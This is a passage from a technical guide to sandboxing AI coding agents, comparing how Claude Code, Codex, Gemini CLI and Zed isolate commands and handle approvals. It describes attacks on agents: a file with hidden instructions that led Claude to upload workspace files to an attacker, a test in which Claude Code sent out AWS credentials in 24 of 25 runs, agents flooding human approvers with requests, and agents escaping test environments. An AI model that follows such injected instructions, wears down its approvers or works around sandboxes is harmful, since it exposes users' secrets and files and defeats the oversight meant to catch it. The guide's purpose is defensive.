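Developers disagree about whether a harness should include a sandbox. In the versions that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mostly from July 2026, Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code could sandbox local commands using operating system features. OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent could run commands in containers. Hermes offered several remote or container environments but didn't isolate commands run on the user's own machine. Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw had no built-in sandbox. Pi's developers defend the omission by arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security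 boundary".

The objection is partly valid, since a user who sees `cat .env` fail may well assume that the agent cannot read the file. But a per-command sandbox still confines the build and its hundreds of dependencies, the programs Ana knows least about. Clearly listing the tools the sandbox covers is a better response to the objection than omitting the sandbox.

### Four products compared

The table shows the behaviour on Linux when a product works differently across operating systems. Each entry's date is the date of the documentation or source code it is based on.

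| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No (June 2026) | Yes (June 2026) | Whole process: no. Individual tools: apparently yes (August 2026) | Apparently yes (August 2026) |
| Default reading | Nearly the whole computer (June 2026) | The whole file system (July 2026) | The project (August 2026) | Most of the file system (August 2026) |
| Default writing | The project (June 2026) | The project and temporary directories, except `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` (May 2026) | The project (August 2026) | The project except git's data, and a temporary `/tmp` (August 2026) |
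| Tools covered | Commands from the Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools (November 2026) | Shell commands and built-in file operations (June 2026) | Either the whole process, or single tools such as the shell and the file writer (August 2026) | Terminal and web fetch (August 2026) |
| If bubblewrap is missing | Runs commands without a sandbox (July 2026), after a warning (June 2026) | Warns and uses a bundled helper (June 2026) | Not documented (August 2026) | May run the command without a sandbox, with a warning in its output (August 2026) |
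| Source | Anthropic, Anthropic, Anthropic | OpenAI, OpenAI, Barbaste and colleagues | Google | Zed |

Two entries in the first row are inferences. Zed documents a setting that turns its sandbox off but none that turns it on, and Google explains only how to turn tool-level sandboxing off. Google lists Docker, Podman, gVisor and LXC among the methods for the whole-process sandbox. It doesn't list bubblewrap, but Barbaste and colleagues found bubblewrap in Gemini CLI's source code. They also report that Google ended the service for consumers on 18 June 2026 but continues it for business licences, so the Gemini column now applies to fewer people.

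Codex and Zed, like Claude Code, let a sandboxed command read `.ssh` and `.aws` by default. In Codex, Ana can hide both directories with entries that the helper turns into mounts. Zed lists no sandbox setting for hiding a path, so with Zed she would have to keep her secrets in another account or run the whole editor in her own sandbox.

### Retrying a command outside the sandbox

All four products offer a way to continue when a legitimate command cannot work inside the sandbox. Suppose a plugin in Ana's build keeps a cache in `/home/ana/.cache/bundler`. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the write, and the build fails. The model reads the error and may retry the command through the shell tool with the parameter `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. Claude Code then treats the command like any unsandboxed one and asks for approval.

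If Ana approves, the build can write its cache, but it can also read her keys and upload them, because the approval removes all of the sandbox's restrictions. Adding the cache directory to `sandbox.filesystem.allowWrite` would let the build write its cache and keep the other restrictions in place.

When a command needs wider access, Gemini CLI asks for the specific directories or network access required, which makes it easier to grant only that access. It can ask before it first runs a command it recognises, such as `npm install`. Zed can also ask for access to a single host or path, but its prompts include an option to run the command without the sandbox. The user can grant a request once, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. Zed requires the agent to give a reason for wider access, but the model writes that reason, so an agent influenced by a prompt injection can supply a plausible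 one.

In Codex, the approval policy controls whether the agent may ask to go beyond the sandbox. Under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to, while under `never` it works within the sandbox's limits without asking. Ana can also have a second model review the actions that need approval. The reviewer refuses any action it rates as critical, and if it times out or returns an unreadable answer, the action doesn't run.

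Claude Code can also have a classifier model review actions in Ana's place. This *auto mode* has been the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. On those plans, a retry outside the sandbox may go ahead without any person having seen it.

### Commands that never enter the sandbox

Some programs do not work in the sandbox, and users can list them so that the harness always runs them outside. In Claude Code, this list is `excludedCommands`. Anthropic suggests adding `docker *` and, on macOS, some command-line programs such as `gh` and `terraform` that cannot verify encrypted connections inside the sandbox. Codex has rules that match the start of a command and determine whether running it outside the sandbox is allowed, is forbidden or requires the user's approval.

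The risk of an entry on such a list depends on everything the program can start. Excluding `npm *` because one script needs a blocked directory would let every script in `package.json` run outside the sandbox, including any the agent adds later. Excluding `docker *` gives the agent access to the Docker socket, and therefore the near-total control over the machine described in the previous section.

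### Starting without a sandbox

By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if bubblewrap or the relay `socat` is not installed. It shows a warning, which a developer may see on a laptop but which may go unread in the logs of a machine that runs the agent overnight. Builds succeed with or without the sandbox, so nothing else reveals that it is missing.

Zed may also continue without bubblewrap, and it puts the warning in the tool's output, which the model always receives but Ana might not read. Zed won't run `bwrap` if the only copy on the search path is setuid, because the model can influence some of the arguments and the program would process them with root privileges. Codex falls back on the bundled helper described earlier.

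Two of Claude Code's settings close the retry and the unsandboxed start:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

With `failIfUnavailable` enabled, Claude Code exits at startup if it cannot set up the sandbox. With `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false`, it ignores the parameter for running a command outside the sandbox. Commands listed in `excludedCommands` still run outside it, so that list needs its own review.

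Ana can test the result by asking the agent to run `touch /home/ana/outside-test` through its shell tool. The command should fail under Claude Code's default write rules. If the file appears in her home directory, either the command ran outside the sandbox or a setting allows writes to that directory.

### How a project can widen an organisation's policy

Suppose Ana's employer requires the sandbox on every developer's machine. It distributes *managed settings*, which have the highest priority, followed by command-line options, a developer's local settings, the project's settings and the user's general settings. For a setting with a single value, such as `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code uses the employer's value and ignores the rest.

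Lists work differently, because Claude Code merges them, as it does with read permissions. This is convenient when each place adds restrictions, since a path denied anywhere stays on the list. But it applies equally to lists of exceptions:

| Where the setting is | `excludedCommands` |
|---|---|
| Employer's managed settings | `docker *` |
| `.claude/settings.json` in the shop | `npm *` |
| Result | `docker *`, `npm *` |

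The project's file is normally part of the repository. So if a colleague adds `npm *` to it to get past a failing script, every npm command runs outside the sandbox for everyone who works on the shop, even though the employer's file hasn't changed.

Administrators can lock two of the lists, one with `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, described earlier, and the other with `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which makes Claude Code accept network domains only from the managed settings. Anthropic states that `excludedCommands` has no such lock. Managed permission rules partly make up for this. A rule that denies a command outright holds regardless of what the project adds, and a rule that requires a prompt should also apply to an excluded command, because the command still goes through the normal permission check. An organisation that needs a firm limit has to put the whole harness inside a boundary that the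 project's files cannot change.

### What the 84% figure measures

Companies that sell coding agents promote sandboxes partly as a way to interrupt users less. In Claude Code's *auto-allow* mode, commands that run in the sandbox need no approval, except in a few cases, such as deleting the home directory. Another mode sandboxes commands but keeps the usual approval prompts.

When Anthropic introduced the feature in October 2025, it reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal usage. In the announcement, it did not say how many users or sessions the figure covered, over what period, what work they involved, or how it chose the sessions it compared, so nobody outside the company can check the figure from what Anthropic published.

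Other users may see a smaller reduction, because Anthropic's staff know the product well and may have had suitable settings for their projects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A developer whose work constantly requires new hosts would still get many requests.

The announcement describes the reduction as safe, but the percentage counts only prompts, not harmful commands that ran or were stopped. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) states that automatically approving sandboxed commands works only if the sandbox is correctly configured. With Claude Code's default reading rules, one of the prompts that disappeared could have been for a command that read Ana's private keys.

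### Whether fewer prompts get more attention

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, slightly more than the 93% it reported in May. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users' own accounts are more direct evidence. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

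Zhong and colleagues found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of file damage. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command whose effect nobody could have judged from reading it. Some reports involved both.

The most direct measurement of how often people stop dangerous commands is a test by Anthropic, summarised on the blog Hyrax. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its classifier, and a blog's summary is a weak basis for exact numbers, but the decline fits what users say about themselves.

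If reviewers do stop a smaller share of dangerous requests as prompts accumulate, a sandbox could help by reducing the number of prompts. The 84% reduction would cut a session of 60 prompts to about 10, and reviewers would then stop 17% of dangerous requests instead of 5%. Five out of six would still get through, so fewer prompts alone would not make human approval a dependable safeguard.

People might consider the remaining requests more carefully than those early prompts. In auto-allow mode, most requests concern a command that would cross the sandbox boundary, and an unusual question is harder to answer by habit. But people may also relax because they believe the sandbox protects them, even while they approve a run outside it. Whether a command causes a prompt also doesn't depend on how dangerous it is. A harmless download from a new host causes one, but a command that deletes Ana's source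 code doesn't, because it stays within the project.

A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) supports this caution. Assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely, it found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are important. In another simulation, an agent flooded the approver with requests. Against one type of approver, this attack always succeeded when requests were unlimited, and succeeded in 45 to 60% of trials with limits. An agent that repeatedly asks to leave the sandbox can therefore cause the approval fatigue that the sandbox was meant to reduce.

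To test whether fewer prompts improve attention, researchers could randomly assign developers to two groups with the same project and the same agent. Both groups would get the same few harmful requests to leave the sandbox and the same number of legitimate ones, but one group would also have to approve every routine command. The researchers would compare how many harmful and legitimate requests each group refused, how long people took, and whether they could explain afterwards what they had allowed. If both groups approved the same harmful requests, the benefit of the sandbox would come from the boundary and not from better attention. The sessions would have to continue for weeks, since a habit may take more than an afternoon to form.

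Existing studies supply most of the method. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) assigned 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens, had each make 12 decisions, and examined their decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules written in advance, approval of each action and automated review. It measured how much unwanted activity each blocked, whether the required work still got done, and how much of the user's time each took. Completed work must be measured because a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

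The content of prompts may matter as much as their number. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary such as a directory, and participants granted such limited permissions about 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompts. Ana can judge a request to write to `/home/ana/.cache/bundler` in a few seconds, but to approve running `npm run build` without the sandbox, she has to vouch for every program the build starts.

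## How several layers limit the damage

When Ana approves a command to run outside the sandbox, bubblewrap no longer restricts it. But if the whole agent runs in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, the command still cannot reach the files on her laptop. This is *defence in depth*, in which each layer limits the harm when others fail. An extra layer helps most when it fails in different situations from the existing layers.

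### The layers from the inside out

| Layer | What it catches that the previous layer misses | Failures it shares with the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Tool calls the model should not have made | A harmful request that looks like the user's own |
| Bubblewrap | Commands that do more than their text suggests | A wrong entry in the settings, an exception that the user approves |
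| Landlock and seccomp, on the same process | A mount that exposes the wrong path, calls to kernel features the tool does not need | Flaws in the Linux kernel, errors in a policy that configures both layers |
| Container or gVisor | Tools that the harness runs outside bubblewrap | For a container, the host's kernel. For both, the directories and hosts the user allows |
| Virtual machine | Most attacks on the host's kernel | Directories, credentials and hosts that the user makes available inside |

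Landlock has to take effect after bubblewrap has built the file tree, because a process under Landlock cannot mount anything. A small helper inside the sandbox can apply the Landlock rules to itself and then start npm. If a harness mounts all of `/home/ana` after covering `.ssh`, the keys reappear, but the kernel still refuses to open them if the Landlock rules allow only the shop and the system directories. Landlock does not help if an editor replaces `.env` and the mask disappears, because the rule for the shop allows access to every file there.

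The seccomp filter reduces the amount of kernel code a tool can attack. For example, a filter that blocks mounting stops the tool from reaching a flaw in the mounting code. But the same kernel enforces the filter, Landlock and bubblewrap's namespaces, so a serious flaw in a system call that every program needs, such as the one for reading files, could defeat all of them at once.

An ordinary container has the same weakness, because it also runs on the host's kernel. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, points out that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape the container. The container's advantage is that it can hold the whole harness, so that the file reader, hooks and plug-in servers have the same boundary as the shell.

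gVisor places a second kernel, an ordinary program written in Go, between the container and Linux. It handles the container's system calls itself, so the tool has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to run code for claude.ai, its chat service.

A virtual machine goes further and gives the tool its own complete Linux kernel. A tool that takes over this kernel still has to break the *hypervisor*, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive its takeover.

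Stronger isolation has practical drawbacks. Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, users had no working agent to help them. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

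### Why layers should fail for different reasons

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their failures are independent. The chance that all three miss the same action is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now add a common flaw that defeats all three in 2% of cases, and assume that they still fail independently in the other 98%:

```
0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098
```

About 2.1% of harmful actions now get through, roughly 21 times as many. A fourth layer can change this figure a lot or hardly at all:

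| Layers | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a common flaw | 2.1% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that misses 10% and has the same flaw | 2.01% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that misses 50% but fails independently of the others | 1.05% |

The weaker layer in the last row helps far more than the stronger one above it because it fails for different reasons. The percentages are invented, and real boundaries rarely fail at a fixed rate. A path is either reachable or not, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will look for one that is. Flaws shared between layers therefore matter even more than they do in this calculation.

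A careless configuration rule can weaken both the permission check and the sandbox, because Claude Code merges paths from its permission rules and its sandbox settings, according to Anthropic. If Ana allows the Edit tool to write to `/home/ana/scripts`, sandboxed shell commands can write there too. A project's own settings could also once exempt commands from an employer's sandbox. According to Anthropic's October 2026 manual, recent versions ignore a repository's `excludedCommands` while an administrator's settings require the sandbox.

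Code that runs before the protections start can also bypass several layers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in what Claude Code did before the user agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, a downloaded repository contained a settings file with a hook, which Claude Code ran at startup without approval and outside the command sandbox. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading such settings. A container around the whole program would have limited the damage even before the fix.

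Data can also get through all the layers by a channel that the user has deliberately opened. Cowork needs access to `api.anthropic.com`, so its proxy allowed that host. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the workspace could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked as designed, and the proxy allowed the upload because the host was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts requests to this host only with the session token issued to that virtual machine.

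Anthropic found the standard hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp dependable, while the parts it had built around them failed. The protection from an outer boundary also depends on how it is actually configured, and several times in 2026 agents reached outside systems from test environments that should have contained them.

### Bubblewrap inside a container

Running bubblewrap inside a container confines each command more tightly than the harness that runs it. But containers usually restrict the operations bubblewrap needs. Docker's default seccomp filter prevents ordinary processes from creating user namespaces and mounting file systems. Docker also hides parts of `/proc`, and the kernel does not let a process in a user namespace mount a fresh copy that would reveal them.

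According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Sandbox mode unavailable in Dev Container unless disabling security options*, the code editor tests at startup whether it can create the namespaces and removes the sandbox option from the menu if the test fails. A user who does not know this may think the product has no sandbox.

Ana can loosen either the container or the inner sandbox. Turning off the container's seccomp filter lets bubblewrap create its namespaces, but gives every other process in the container the same extra access to the kernel. A custom filter that permits only the calls bubblewrap needs is safer, though any process in the container can still use those calls.

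For the problem with `/proc`, Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting reuses the container's existing copy, as described earlier. An older version of the manual, from June 2026, warned that this mode "considerably weakens security". Whether that matters depends on the container:

| | Container that makes up for the weaker setting | Container that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Files from the host | The shop only | All of `/home/ana` |
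| Docker socket | Absent | Mounted |
| Credentials | None, or a narrow token for the task | Ana's own cloud and SSH keys |
| Network | Only the hosts the task needs | Unrestricted |
| User | An ordinary account | root, with extra privileges |

In the first container, a tool can see the harness and the container's other running commands through the reused `/proc`, but none of Ana's programs on the host. The second container adds little protection to make up for a weaker inner sandbox. Ana should repeat her dummy-secret test in whichever container she uses, because a profile that worked on her laptop may behave differently there.

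Running Gemini CLI's Docker sandbox from inside a container can weaken the outer layer. Google instructs the user to share the host's Docker socket with the container, and the host then starts a second container beside the first. The sandboxed tool does not need the socket, but the harness has it, so an attacker who takes over the harness can use Docker to control the host. Docker offers an alternative that gives the agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel and Docker service, so the agent can build containers without access to the host's Docker service.

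### Sandlock

Landlock and seccomp can also form a sandbox without bubblewrap. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a program of about 7,000 lines of Rust that needs no administrator rights, container image or new file tree to restrict a command.

Sandlock divides its rules into two groups. Rules that can be set before the command starts, such as which directories it may read, go to Landlock and an ordinary seccomp filter, and the kernel enforces them on its own. Other rules depend on what the program does while it runs. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a *supervisor*, a process outside the sandbox that determines how to handle the call.

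Suppose Ana allows connections only to the npm registry. When npm tries to connect, the destination address is in npm's memory, where an ordinary filter cannot read it. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the list of allowed addresses and uses that copy to make the connection on npm's behalf. If it let the original call continue instead, the kernel would read the address from npm's memory again, and another thread in the program could have changed it after the check.

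Sandlock looks up permitted host names once, at the start, and keeps the addresses. This prevents the DNS rebinding attack that Codex's proxy only partly guards against. A harness can also tighten the rules during a run, for example by removing network access when an installation finishes and the tests begin.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a computer with a six-core processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. Redis, which appears in the table, is a database that keeps its data in memory.

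| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Redis response time that 99% of requests stay within | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long as without a sandbox |
| Small network exchange through the supervisor, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

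The start-up time matters if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. For 200 commands, it totals about 1.2 seconds with Sandlock and 53 seconds with Docker. A harness that keeps one container running avoids most of Docker's start-up time. The supervisor's extra 35 microseconds per exchange are negligible compared with an internet request that takes a tenth of a second.

The paper also lists start-up times of about 30 ms for bubblewrap and the similar tool Firejail, 100 ms for Firecracker (which runs small virtual machines), 200 ms for gVisor and 300 ms for Docker without administrator rights. These figures appear in a feature comparison, and the benchmarks compare Sandlock only with Docker, so the paper does not establish how much faster Sandlock is than bubblewrap. Wang also works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock.

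In a separate test, all ten checks of the restrictions gave the expected result. For example, reads outside the permitted directories and a connection to an unlisted host were refused. The supervisor could still have flaws that ten checks would miss, and Anthropic's experience suggests that new code of this kind deserves the closest review. Sandlock also depends on the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks they consider. They recommend small virtual machines when hostile users share a server.

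Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different rights. One stage might read the shop's order data without network access and pass a summary to a second stage that can use the network but cannot open the data, even if an attacker takes over that stage. But the first stage could still put a secret in the summary, because Sandlock does not check what passes between the stages.

### The instruction that 24 of 25 runs followed

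In the February 2026 exercise described at the start, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a prompt to read AWS credentials and send them out, and Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences offered little protection because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it. An approval prompt might also have failed, since the employee expected the agent to follow the steps.

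A file boundary that excludes `.aws` would have stopped the theft at the first step. Bubblewrap can provide this boundary, but only with a profile like Ana's. Claude Code's default profile leaves the file readable, so the agent could still have read the key from inside the bubblewrap sandbox. Landlock rules that allow access only to the project would also have blocked the read, as would a container or virtual machine without the credentials. Cowork keeps credentials in the host's keychain, a protected password store, and they never enter the virtual machine.

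A network boundary would have stopped the upload instead, provided the user could not approve the new host. Claude Code's `strictAllowlist` setting refuses unlisted hosts without asking the user. The file boundary is the better protection, because if the agent can read the key but not send it, the key is still in the session's messages and may leave later by another route.

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone noticed that other agents read that chat. The team added a unique marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

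### What agents damage and what users recover

Zhong and colleagues provide the broadest evidence so far on what happens after the protections fail. Of the 290 public reports they examined, 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 describe a demonstrated attack. They analysed the consequences of these 207, leaving out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

| Aspect | What the reports describe |
|---|---|
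| Kind of damage | Unwanted writes 44%, deletion 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Place | Outside the project 42%, inside it 58% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, with considerable effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

A sandbox that makes only the project writable prevents much of the damage outside it. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` without escaping the character. The shell replaced it with the path of the home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. With Ana's profile, the same mistake would delete files in the shop but leave the rest of her real home directory untouched. The sandbox does not prevent most of the 58% inside the project, because the agent needs to write there.

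People are more likely to publish dramatic losses than minor ones, so the 40% with partial or total loss probably overstates the share among all accidents. It still shows that users often lack a usable copy when they need one. Git helps recover committed files, but the researchers note that it omits ignored files and that an agent can delete the history if `.git` is writable.

The experimental file system YoloFS keeps every change separate from the real files until the user accepts it, somewhat like a persistent overlay. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent or the user can undo one command and keep the rest. In the 11 tests with hidden damage, Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in 10. With YoloFS, the real files survived in all 11, including the three in which Claude did not undo the damage itself. In one of these, a setup script replaced `.env` and another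 settings file with default values, and Claude treated this as normal for an installation. The user could still reject the change before it reached the real project.

The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. In a large project, a user may overlook a harmful change in a long list and accept it. In the researchers' tests, YoloFS's speeds for ordinary reading and writing were within 2% of the underlying file system's. But YoloFS runs as part of the kernel, so installing it requires administrator rights and adds code to a component that several other layers depend on.

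### A deletion in the shop

Suppose the shop's `package.json` contains a script for removing old build output:

```
"clean": "rm -rf \"$BUILD_DIR\"/*"
```

In Ana's terminal, `BUILD_DIR` contains the path of the `dist` directory. Her sandbox profile clears the environment variables, so inside the sandbox the variable is empty and `npm run clean` applies to `/*`, everything in the file tree. The agent runs the command without knowing this.

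The permission rules check only the command `npm run clean`. A rule against deleting the home directory does not match, because the dangerous command is inside the script. A classifier that examines the script might detect the risk, but it would also need the information that the variable is empty.

Bubblewrap limits what the command can delete. The system programs under `/usr` and the `.git` directory are read-only, and a mask protects `.env`. The sandbox doesn't contain `.ssh`, `.aws` or Ana's other projects. But the command deletes the source code, `package.json` and the installed packages, because they are writable.

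Landlock has separate rights for writing to files and removing them, so a harness could let the agent write but not delete. Cowork offers a similar mode for shared folders. However, many builds need to remove or replace files and would fail under this restriction. It would also still allow overwriting, which Zhong and colleagues found to be slightly more common than deletion. A seccomp filter would be no better, since it could only block deletion everywhere, including in `/tmp`.

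A container or virtual machine saves the source code if the agent works on a separate copy of the repository, because the command then deletes only the copy. If the container or virtual machine mounts the real shop directory, the command can still delete the original. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's cloud sessions can work on a copy from GitHub in a virtual machine.

Ana can recover most of the project from her own terminal:

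```
cd /home/ana/shop
git restore .
npm ci
```

`git restore .` restores every tracked file to the version Ana last committed or staged, and `npm ci` reinstalls the package versions recorded in the project's lock file. This recovery works because the profile kept the history read-only. If the tool had needed to commit, it could have damaged the history too, and Ana would need a copy that the agent cannot rewrite, stored on another machine.

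Git cannot restore edits that she had never added to it. For those, she needs a snapshot from before the session. On Btrfs, a Linux file system with built-in snapshots, she can take one with a single command if the shop is a *subvolume*, a part of the file system that Btrfs can copy separately:

```
btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /home/ana/shop /home/ana/snapshots/shop-before
```

The snapshot is read-only and takes almost no space at first, because it shares unchanged data with the original. It is outside the shop, so the sandbox does not contain it. After the accident, Ana should copy back only the missing files, since restoring the whole snapshot would undo any good work done since it was taken. The snapshot is on the same disk as the shop, so it does not replace a backup on another device. It also contains the real `.env`, and she has to remember this if she later changes what the sandbox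 can read.

### A leaked password

Suppose Ana asks the agent to run tests that connect to a database. She gives the tests a profile with a readable `.env`, a connection to the test database and access to the npm registry through a proxy. One of the shop's packages has become malicious and tries to steal the database password.

The permission rules check the command `npm test`, which Ana wants to run. Bubblewrap exposes the password and Landlock allows reading it because the tests need it. The seccomp filter cannot distinguish the theft from an ordinary read. If the tests run in a container or virtual machine, the password has to be there too.

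The proxy blocks connections to the attacker's server, but the npm registry also accepts uploads, so the package could try to publish the password there under the attacker's account. Ana approved the registry for downloads, just as Anthropic had allowed its own service without considering uploads to other people's accounts. A proxy that permits only download requests prevents this upload, although the package can still send the password as part of a download address. Installing the packages first and then running the tests without access to the registry would be safer.

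Restoring a snapshot can't undo a password leak, so the damage depends on what the password gives access to. Ana's password opens a test database with invented customers. An attacker could delete the test data, which she can recreate, but could not read real orders. If the database also accepts connections only from her own network, the attacker may not be able to use the password at all.

She can also limit how long a stolen credential works. In the PostgreSQL database, she can give a password an expiry time, after which the server accepts no new logins with it. Open connections continue, so Ana has to close those separately. For cloud services, Podala Narasimha recommends short-lived credentials that a service issues for one task, and tokens that only one recipient accepts. A program that uses a stolen key immediately can still do damage within an hour, so short-lived credentials also need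 narrow rights.

Claude Code can also keep some credentials out of the sandbox by using placeholders, as the iron-proxy described earlier does, and recent versions can do this for Amazon's signed requests too. A user can mask only part of a file by describing the secret with a text pattern, but Anthropic warns that if the pattern matches nothing, the real file stays readable by default. Ana can set `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` to block the file instead. A placeholder does not suit her database password, because most database programs connect directly rather than through the proxy.

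Expiry works even if nobody notices the theft. Zhong and colleagues found that the affected user never noticed in 8% of cases, and these were typically silent thefts of credentials. If Ana discovers the leak, she should change the password at once, close the open connections and check the database's log for logins she cannot explain. She should remove the malicious package before running the tests again, or it will steal the new password too.
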